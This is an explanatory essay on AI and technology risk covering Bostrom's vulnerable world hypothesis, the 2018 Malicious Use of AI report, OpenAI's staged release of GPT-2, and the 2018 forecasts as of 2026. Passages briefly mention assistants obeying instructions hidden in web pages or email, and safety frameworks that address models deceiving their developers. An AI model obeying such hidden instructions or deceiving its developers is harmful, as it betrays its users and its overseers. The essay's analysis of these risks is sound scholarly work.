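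Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a virus that kills billions in the same time, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

A Type 2a vulnerability does not require fanatics, because strategic incentives can lead states to cause a catastrophe. During the Cold War, each superpower kept missiles on submarines that strategists widely believed the other could not find, so neither could count on escaping retaliation by attacking first. Bostrom notes that this belief may have been wrong, since a former American commander said the US knew for a time where the Soviet submarines were. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, and both sides had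 known this, each would have had reason to strike before the other did. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could also create this kind of vulnerability.

Type 0 covers honest mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists detonated a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would not contribute to the explosion, did contribute. Bostrom notes that it was lucky the error was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

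Bostrom does not count an ignited atmosphere as a clear case of Type 0, because a true Type-0 disaster would happen even if everybody were cooperating. If the physicists had put the risk at 1% and needed ten years to rule it out, they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The disaster would then have come partly from rivalry, which makes it Type 2a.

### One person in a million

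The table is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that each person with a destructive capability has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, independently of everyone else. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual.

| People with the capability | Chance that at least one uses it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
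| 10 million | Over 99.99% |

The formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here p is the chance that any one person wants to do harm rather than the chance of an honest misjudgement. People are as likely to want to do harm in the first row as in the last, but more of them can in the last because the technology has become easier to use.

A single use of a weapon is enough to devastate civilization only if the weapon spreads by itself, as a virus does. If each bomb destroys one city, hundreds of people would have to use one, but they would not need to coordinate. If all eight billion people could make such a bomb and one in a million used it, there would be about 8,000 attacks.

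The result depends heavily on the share of people who would use the weapon, which nobody has measured. If it were only one in a billion, a million people could have the weapon with a 0.1% chance of an attack. The calculation also assumes that people with the necessary skill are as likely as anyone else to want to commit mass murder. That may be too pessimistic about today's virologists, who have trained for years among colleagues who might notice something wrong. The assumption would be more realistic if a machine supplied the skill to anyone who asked.

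### Four ways to stabilize the world

Bostrom considers four general ways to prevent a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. The first is to restrict technological development. Stopping all of it would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing, and he regards the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He finds narrower limits more sensible, such as discouraging research on using lasers to enrich uranium. Changing the order of inventions can also gain time, but it is not a lasting solution if attack remains easier than defence even once technology is mature.

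The second way is to change what people want. This could help with Type 2a, where a handful of governments make the decisions. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less frightening if relations between the superpowers were like those between Finland and Sweden.

Reducing the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would do little about Type 1 vulnerabilities. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would require one willing attacker, a hundred or ten thousand, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of such people would therefore prevent disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. He suggests that halving it would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%.

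Greater altruism would also do little to protect against Type 2b vulnerabilities. Suppose some private act saves people a small share of their annual income but would devastate civilization if half the world did it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic and resisted until the saving reached 2%, that would help only if the saving were between 1% and 2%.

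Bostrom also rejects several familiar precautions as general solutions. Censorship does not stop others from making the same discovery. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Policing mainly addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities. Type 2a vulnerabilities require global governance, because a state that perfectly controls its own citizens may still attack its neighbour, and better domestic control has historically helped states to tax, conscript and fight. Some dangers would require both. If one person could release a virus that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country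 to a failed state that shelters pirates.

### The freedom tag

To show how far preventive policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom says in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the system's other possible uses.

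Bostrom does not predict what this surveillance would cost, but he writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. (That is more than a trillion dollars a year, which is under 1% only if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries.) He thinks that at that price the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The technical side is easier to imagine now than in 2019, because AI models can describe what is happening in a video.

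Errors would make the system harder to run than its price suggests. In a hypothetical example, one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, or 8,000 people worldwide. The software catches them all, but each year it also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Officers would have to deal with eight million false alarms a year, a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom supposes that after the destruction of several major cities, the public might accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The software in this example would have to produce a tenth as many false alarms to meet even that standard.

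Bostrom doubts there would be time to build a monitoring system after a black ball appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next how anybody could use it as a weapon, whereas a reliable system would take many years to build. He therefore discusses building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He admits that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests reducing the danger with structured transparency, one of the twelve concepts on Sandberg's list. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only what they needed.

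In practice, Bostrom recommends starting with much smaller steps. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine.

### Whether the protection is worth the danger

Bostrom acknowledges that his paper says "almost nothing" about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are small. He briefly notes, for example, that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down everyone who lives differently. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the weight of this reason depends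 on how probable the hypothesis is, but he offers no overall verdict.

Bostrom's earlier work gives critics a good argument that tyranny is the greater risk. He counts a stable world regime that permanently blocks progress as an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would be horrifying, but the survivors could probably recover. Someone who follows his maxipok rule should therefore be very reluctant to prevent such a disaster by making a permanent tyranny more likely. Accepting that risk is easier to justify if repeated attacks would make recovery impossible, or if the black ball could kill everyone, but either claim is stronger than the hypothesis as he defines it.

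Bostrom replies that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible, since governments tend to expand surveillance after attacks, but it assumes that the project would remain careful. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, Sanchez wrote, but the cameras would be hard to remove and dangerous in the hands of anyone who ignored it.

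The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in Vox that universal surveillance would not stop police from enforcing laws selectively or governments from criminalizing legitimate behaviour. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

Defence may also keep pace with attack. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a vulnerability closes when people can stop the damage at a reasonable cost. Nielsen points out that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, building laws and a fire service. A new virus might likewise do limited damage in a world with very fast vaccines and clean indoor air. Buterin's defensive acceleration rests on this hope. The hope is weakest for nuclear weapons, since nobody has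 found an adequate defence against them in eighty years.

The hardest criticism to answer is that a thought experiment could help to justify real surveillance. A government can say that a black ball may be coming, and nobody can prove otherwise, because the hypothesis covers every technology that people might invent. If the danger never arrives, the government can claim that surveillance prevented it. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, but a device that records everything would not be limited to those acts.

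Some of Bostrom's early readers worried about how the idea would spread. A commenter on the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom’s new paper)* feared that the panopticon might become "too sticky a meme", but was somewhat reassured that the press had hardly noticed the paper. But in April 2019 the technology site Futurism ran the headline "Professor: Total surveillance is the only way to save humanity". Several other outlets published similar stories, and the paper's caveats received less attention than the necklace.

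### Friendly worlds and fragile worlds

Nielsen's alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", is that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses, which are not exact opposites.

Nielsen held the friendly view for most of his life. It supports the familiar policy of pursuing basic science vigorously and banning only particular harmful products, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He now doubts that this policy can last forever. He thinks much of the disagreement about AI and biological risk depends on whether people believe in "recipes for ruin", simple instructions for causing catastrophe cheaply. He expected people to answer yes or no, but found that many avoid the question and so accept a friendly world by default.

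Even so, he is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's panopticon and suspects there are alternatives. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now. As modest evidence that some forms of surveillance are less harmful than others, he notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet has done relatively little harm with it. But Apple cannot arrest anybody, so the comparison is weak evidence about a system designed to let the state intervene.

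A civilization might also collapse without drawing a black ball. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim proposes a fifth kind of vulnerability, in which white and grey balls accumulate until the systems that depend on them become too fragile. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and the family could borrow from neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a single failure can affect many farms at once.

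Manheim gives a simple model. If a system needs every one of its parts to work, its chance of failure is 1 minus the product of each part's chance of working. With 100 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 63% chance of failing that year. Real systems have backups, and Manheim notes that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. But he worries that businesses usually pay for efficiency instead, and that engineers prepare only for the failures they expect. He accepts that the hypothesis would be wrong if new technologies came to favour robustness, if resources became so abundant that backups cost little, or if people got much better at spotting weak points.

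Fragility requires different remedies from those Bostrom considers. Watching individuals does not help when nobody intends any harm. A global monitoring system could make matters worse, because it would be another complex system that everyone depends on.

### Bill Joy's argument and the trail since 2019

Bostrom named and defined the hypothesis, but the fear behind it is much older. The EA Forum's reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version to a speech the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

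The closest precedent is Bill Joy's *Wired* essay of 2000. The Register (2000) reported that Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and large facilities, which in practice limited them to governments. The new technologies would need mostly knowledge, so a single person might be able to use them, and some of their products could copy themselves.

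Joy's essay described Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability nineteen years before Bostrom named it. Bostrom knew the essay and cited it in 2002. He added the other three types, the threshold for devastation, and the idea that vulnerability depends on how the world is governed. He also had less faith than Joy in giving up dangerous research as a remedy.

Joy's influence on the current AI debate is easier to see than Bostrom's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The essay describes five risks to civilization from powerful AI, one of which is that small groups will gain biological and cyber weapons. Amodei discusses that risk under the heading "A surprising and terrible empowerment". A blog post, *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*,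 identifies the heading as an echo of Joy's warning about the "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

Another of Amodei's five risks is that governments will use AI to establish totalitarian rule, and he proposes legal limits on AI-powered surveillance. He shares the fear behind Type 1 but would restrict the technology the freedom tag depends on.

Other writers use similar reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and lists new weapons of mass destruction among the resulting challenges. In Bostrom's image, people would draw balls from the urn much faster and have less time to react to each one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials, with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody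 releases their weights. It credits that point to Brundage et al. (2018), published a year before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal.

Governments have made little official use of the hypothesis. The Bletchley Declaration, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 contain neither Bostrom's term nor the black ball. The worry about individuals does appear in official texts. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, singled out models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers AI that lowers the barriers to such attacks. But governments had feared terrorists with these weapons at least since 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, so they did not need the hypothesis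 to see the problem.

The paper's practical recommendations also have older sources. Bostrom wanted closer oversight of companies that make DNA to order. Governments have since shown more interest in this, but the US government had already published screening guidance for those companies in 2010. His broader proposals are probably harder for an official to use. A regulator cannot tell from a hypothesis about unknown inventions which product to inspect, and few politicians would want to defend requiring every citizen to wear a camera around their neck.

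## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI

A year before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal, several of his colleagues examined a nearer danger than his black balls, which nobody has invented yet. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI. It loosely defines malicious use as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and considers only technology that was available or plausible within five years.

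### Two days in Oxford

The report began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence helped organize it. Eight of the 36 listed participants came from FHI. The others included specialists in computer security, drones and the law of war, and staff from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI.

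On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to imagine attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to all attendees and outside experts. The report came out in February 2018 with 26 authors.

| Institution | Authors |
|---|---|
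| Future of Humanity Institute | 7 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank | 2 |
| Endgame, a computer security company | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 8 |

FHI supplied the lead author and the largest group, but nearly three quarters of the authors worked elsewhere. Bostrom was not an author, but the authors thank him for comments or conversations and cite *Superintelligence* in their conclusion.

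"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" mentions earlier discussions of the subject at a congressional hearing, in a workshop organized by the White House and in a report from the Department of Homeland Security. A 2017 Harvard study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had also covered similar ground with a focus on American national security, and Allen became one of the 2018 report's 26 authors. Brundage and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively.

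### What makes AI useful to an attacker

The analysis starts from six properties of AI.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| It has both harmful and beneficial uses | A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives |
| It is cheap to run and easy to scale up | One facial recognition system can watch many cameras |
| It can exceed human ability | No human team could choose a flight path for every drone in a swarm |
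| It increases anonymity and psychological distance | An assassin who uses an autonomous weapon need not see the victim |
| It spreads quickly | Other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks |
| It has unusual weaknesses | Changing a few pixels can make a system misread a stop sign |

From these properties, Brundage and colleagues predicted that existing threats would expand, new ones would appear, and the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

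*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* uses spear phishing, or sending someone a fraudulent message tailored to them, as its main example of an expanding threat. If a criminal spends an hour, worth $30, on each message and one message in a hundred succeeds, each success costs $3,000, so it isn't worth targeting anyone with less than that to steal. If a language model cuts the cost of a message to 3 cents, each success costs $3, and almost everyone becomes worth attacking. The criminal may not need to speak the victim's language either.

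The AI doesn't have to write as well as the criminal did. If its messages worked only one time in a thousand, each success would still cost just $30. When it announced the report, the University of Cambridge warned that even AI with "subhuman" abilities could cause trouble, because it is much easier to scale up than a human workforce.

The report sorts attacks into three domains and illustrates each with short fictional scenarios. Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, such as automated hacking. Physical security covers attacks on people and infrastructure. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins the German finance ministry's own robots, sweeps the corridors until it recognizes the minister's face, and then explodes. Political security covers surveillance, personalized propaganda and forged recordings of politicians. "Deepfakes", videos in which software swaps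 one person's face for another's, began to spread online while the report was being written.

Brundage and colleagues left open whether attack or defence would win in the long run. They expected governments and large companies to protect themselves first, leaving individuals, small businesses and poorer states dependent on whatever protection was built into the products they used. They also thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

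### Four recommendations and a list of questions

The report makes four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm.
3. The AI field should borrow good practices from fields with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
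4. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

Much of this is general advice that people should talk to each other. The authors kept it general because they considered their work exploratory and did not want to make detailed proposals that might prove unworkable. The more specific ideas appear in four areas for further research, mostly as questions.

The first area is what AI developers can learn from computer security. Workshop participants saw clear value in red teaming, in which an organization has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. They were much more sceptical about formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, because modern AI systems are complex. They also discussed chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original.

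The second area is openness. AI researchers usually published their methods and often their code, and the report discusses whether they should sometimes delay or withhold results. It suggests three possibilities: assessing the risks before publication, sharing sensitive work only with trusted organizations, and "central access", in which customers use a model on its owner's computers without receiving a copy. Shevlane later developed central access into structured access.

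One remaining area is a culture of responsibility among researchers, including ethics teaching and whistleblower protection. The other is technical and legal measures, such as protecting privacy and monitoring who has large amounts of computing power.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy has costs, and they warned against citing the risk of misuse as an excuse for it "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". A year later, critics accused OpenAI of something similar.

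### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

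The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. Most of these dangers also appear in the 2018 report, and three of its authors, Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Brundage, helped to write the announcement. Brundage had by then moved to OpenAI.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it adopted a "staged release" plan to publish larger versions over several months and share the largest with selected partners in the meantime.

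| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Partners used the time to study how the model might cause harm. In an experiment by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. This comparison overstates the quality of the model's typical output, because a person had picked some of its better attempts, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

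OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them by GPT-2, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

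Limiting access to the model proved difficult. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, so two people who disagreed with withholding it had again made the decision for everyone. OpenAI released the original on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

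The delay may explain that result, by discouraging misuse or giving people time to prepare, or the model may never have been good enough to interest criminals. The replications count against the first explanation, since anyone determined to use such a model could have obtained one by late August. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

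*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response to the February announcement from researchers in language processing as largely negative. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract attention. The Next Web argued that the headlines should have read "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and many of the stories published together on 14 February described an AI too dangerous to release.

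OpenAI's defenders could point to its charter from the year before, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider how others might misuse what they released. OpenAI also eventually published the full model's code and weights, which a company guarding a trade secret would not have done.

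OpenAI's later conduct is harder to interpret. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger model, and never published the weights. Controlling access protected the public from some misuse but also protected OpenAI's revenue, so outsiders could not tell which purpose came first. The 2018 report had raised this concern and recommended that developers explain their reasons publicly so that others could judge those reasons.

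*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a stronger remedy, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who received early access to a model. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing their access over an unflattering finding. But staged release depends on keeping the model secure between stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

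### The forecasts, eight years later

The report's scenarios were illustrations, and the authors warned that some might not be technically possible within five years. Press coverage gave the predictions a longer horizon, with Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describing them as forecasts for the next decade. Several of them look premature if the deadline was 2023 but good if it is 2028.

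| Forecast in 2018 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks become cheaper and more frequent | Held, but AI agents only began hacking on a large scale in 2025 and 2026 |
| Forged voices and videos become convincing | Held |
| Attackers exploit flaws in AI systems | Held, mostly through a different kind of flaw |
| Automated propaganda sways politics | Much more AI content, little evidence that it changes votes |
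| Attacks become harder to trace | Mixed |
| Terrorists use autonomous robots and drone swarms | Little evidence |

In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Many security professionals expected one soon, and 62% of respondents to a survey at the Black Hat security conference thought attackers would use AI within a year. Clear public evidence of serious attacks in which AI did much of the work took considerably longer to appear.

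In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to help steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded and some of the model's reported findings were false. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since early 2024, and that most were adding AI to old methods. Both companies see only their own customers and choose which cases to publish, so their reports show that misuse happens but not how common it is.

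On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that Britain might face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted him as saying that this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The danger was that attackers could find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale. Software makers were already fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

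Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explained in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to operate, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Organizations that had neglected basic precautions had less room for error. This closely matches the expansion of existing threats described in the 2018 report, including the expectation that poorly protected organizations would suffer most.

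The attackers were using software designed for red teaming, along with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. Participants in the Oxford workshop had wanted AI developers to adopt red teaming, among other practices. It is still a good practice, but its tools can be used for harm as well as good, like most of the technology in the report.

Open models also help explain the mixed result on tracing attacks. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what its users asked for, which is how Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in such detail. Attackers who download a model and run it themselves leave no such record. Whether AI makes an attacker harder to identify depends partly on whose computers the model runs on. The report discussed this factor under central access but did not include it in its forecast.

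Of the predictions about new threats, the one about forged voices and faces has held up best. The authors suggested that AI might "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of his colleagues. In 2025 somebody used an imitation of US secretary of state Marco Rubio's voice to contact foreign ministers.

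Attackers have also begun to exploit flaws specific to AI systems. The report focused on images altered to fool a classifier and on corrupted training data. The more pressing problem now is that an AI assistant may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email. Few people could have anticipated this in 2018, when hardly anyone had an assistant that read their email and acted on it.

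The political forecasts are harder to judge. AI-made advertisements appeared in the 2026 US midterm elections, and the report correctly predicted that AI would make such material cheap to produce. But it expected many of the problems to come from hidden networks of automated accounts, whereas these were ordinary paid advertisements. Their appearance also doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind.

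The report's forecasts about physical attacks have the least evidence behind them. Cheap drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and Mexican drug cartels have used them to drop explosives. Both uses fit the report's concern about drones, but the cartels have relied mainly on human pilots. No attack resembling the report's scenario of an assassination by cleaning robot is publicly known. A robot that works reliably among strangers is harder to build than a program that writes a convincing email, and the report noted that robotics was progressing more slowly than other parts of AI.

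The report's largest omission was biology. Its section on physical security is about robots and drones, and it discusses biotechnology mainly as a field whose rules AI researchers might copy. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had both applied stricter safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The report's general reasoning covers this case, since it predicted that AI would give unskilled people abilities that had once required expertise, but the example it gave was a self-aiming sniper rifle.

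### From a report title to an official category

In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence discussed the report in *AI in the UK*, and recommended that applicants for public AI research funding be required to explain how their work might be misused by others and how they would prevent it. This resembles the report's second recommendation and is the clearest sign that the report directly influenced a parliament, although the committee had also heard from many other witnesses.

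In the United States, a House subcommittee listed malicious use as one of its four main concerns in *Rise of the Machines*, a white paper published that September. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the malicious use report, had testified to the subcommittee in April.

In November 2020 the European police agency Europol published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with a United Nations crime research institute and the security company Trend Micro. Its title closely resembles the 2018 report's, and it takes a similar approach, separating what criminals were already doing, such as making deepfakes, from what they might do next.

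Malicious use has since become a standard category of AI risk. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 warns of "intentional misuse" alongside problems of control. The International AI Safety Report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the 2025 edition, malicious use covers fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The first three fit within the 2018 report's digital and political domains. The fourth, which the 2018 report largely missed, takes the place of that report's drones and robots.

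AI companies make a similar distinction in their frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework groups one set of dangerous capabilities under "misuse" and deals separately with models that might deceive their developers. OpenAI's 2025 framework distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model. The distinction is practical because a company can ban a malicious customer but has to retrain or restrict a misaligned model.

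The words "malicious" and "misuse" are weak evidence of the report's influence, because both are ordinary English and specialists in computer security and biology used them long before 2018. The authors' careers are a more plausible link between the report and the companies. Amodei and Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and Dafoe, another of the 26 authors, moved to DeepMind.

### Did the report blame the wrong people?

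One criticism is that the report overstated AI's role in crimes that people already commit without it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the hacking tools it saw in 2026 gave typical attackers no new capability.

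Brundage and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. They wrote that propaganda does not need AI to be effective and that falling hardware prices also made attacks easier. Their main claim was that AI lowers the cost of attacks, and a familiar crime can do far more damage once it costs a thousandth as much to commit. The Hong Kong fraud would also have been very difficult without AI. The criticism is stronger for elections, where lies were never expensive to produce. The difficult part is getting people to see and believe them, and cheaper video does little to help with that.

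Another criticism is that attention to criminals and terrorists distracts from the harm that respectable organizations do with AI. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it relied on risk-scoring software that counted foreign nationality against applicants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The officials were not trying to undermine anyone's security, so the case falls outside the report's definition of malicious use.

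"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sets aside unemployment, careless races between developers and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast, though it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent". According to the paper, researchers had so far paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias than to deliberate ones. Its scope extends beyond criminals to surveillance by authoritarian states and the power of social media companies to influence opinion.

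A report limited to malicious use can encourage a narrow view of AI risk, as Allan Dafoe, one of its co-authors, soon argued. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), he and Remco Zwetsloot wrote that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. This division can hide the pressures that made the harm likely, such as competition between companies or countries. The International AI Safety Report's third category, systemic risks, can include such harms.

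The criticism also applies to the remedies, because central access, like structured access, concentrates power in a few companies. Some participants at the Oxford workshop considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. The report mentions their view in an appendix but doesn't pursue it because it is outside the report's scope. A government that adopted central access to prevent misuse would still have to decide how to supervise the companies that provided it.

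## The 2020 report on verifiable claims by AI developers

To supervise AI companies, governments need to know what those companies are doing, and in 2020 they mostly had to rely on what the companies told them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways for outsiders to check developers' claims about their AI systems. Brundage and Avin had also led the 2018 report on malicious use.

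### Principles that outsiders couldn't check

By then more than 80 AI organizations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. These were not binding, and people outside a company usually couldn't tell whether it followed them. Critics called this "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep aircraft safe, rather than because of its publicity about safety. These safeguards can fail too, as they did before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

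Developers also need evidence of their rivals' precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut their precautions for fear of losing to each other. If companies could check each other's precautions, a careful one would have less reason to assume its rivals were careless. Such cooperation carries a legal risk, because American courts do not accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that price competition between engineers would endanger the public. Brundage and colleagues advised companies to decide in advance exactly what they may share.

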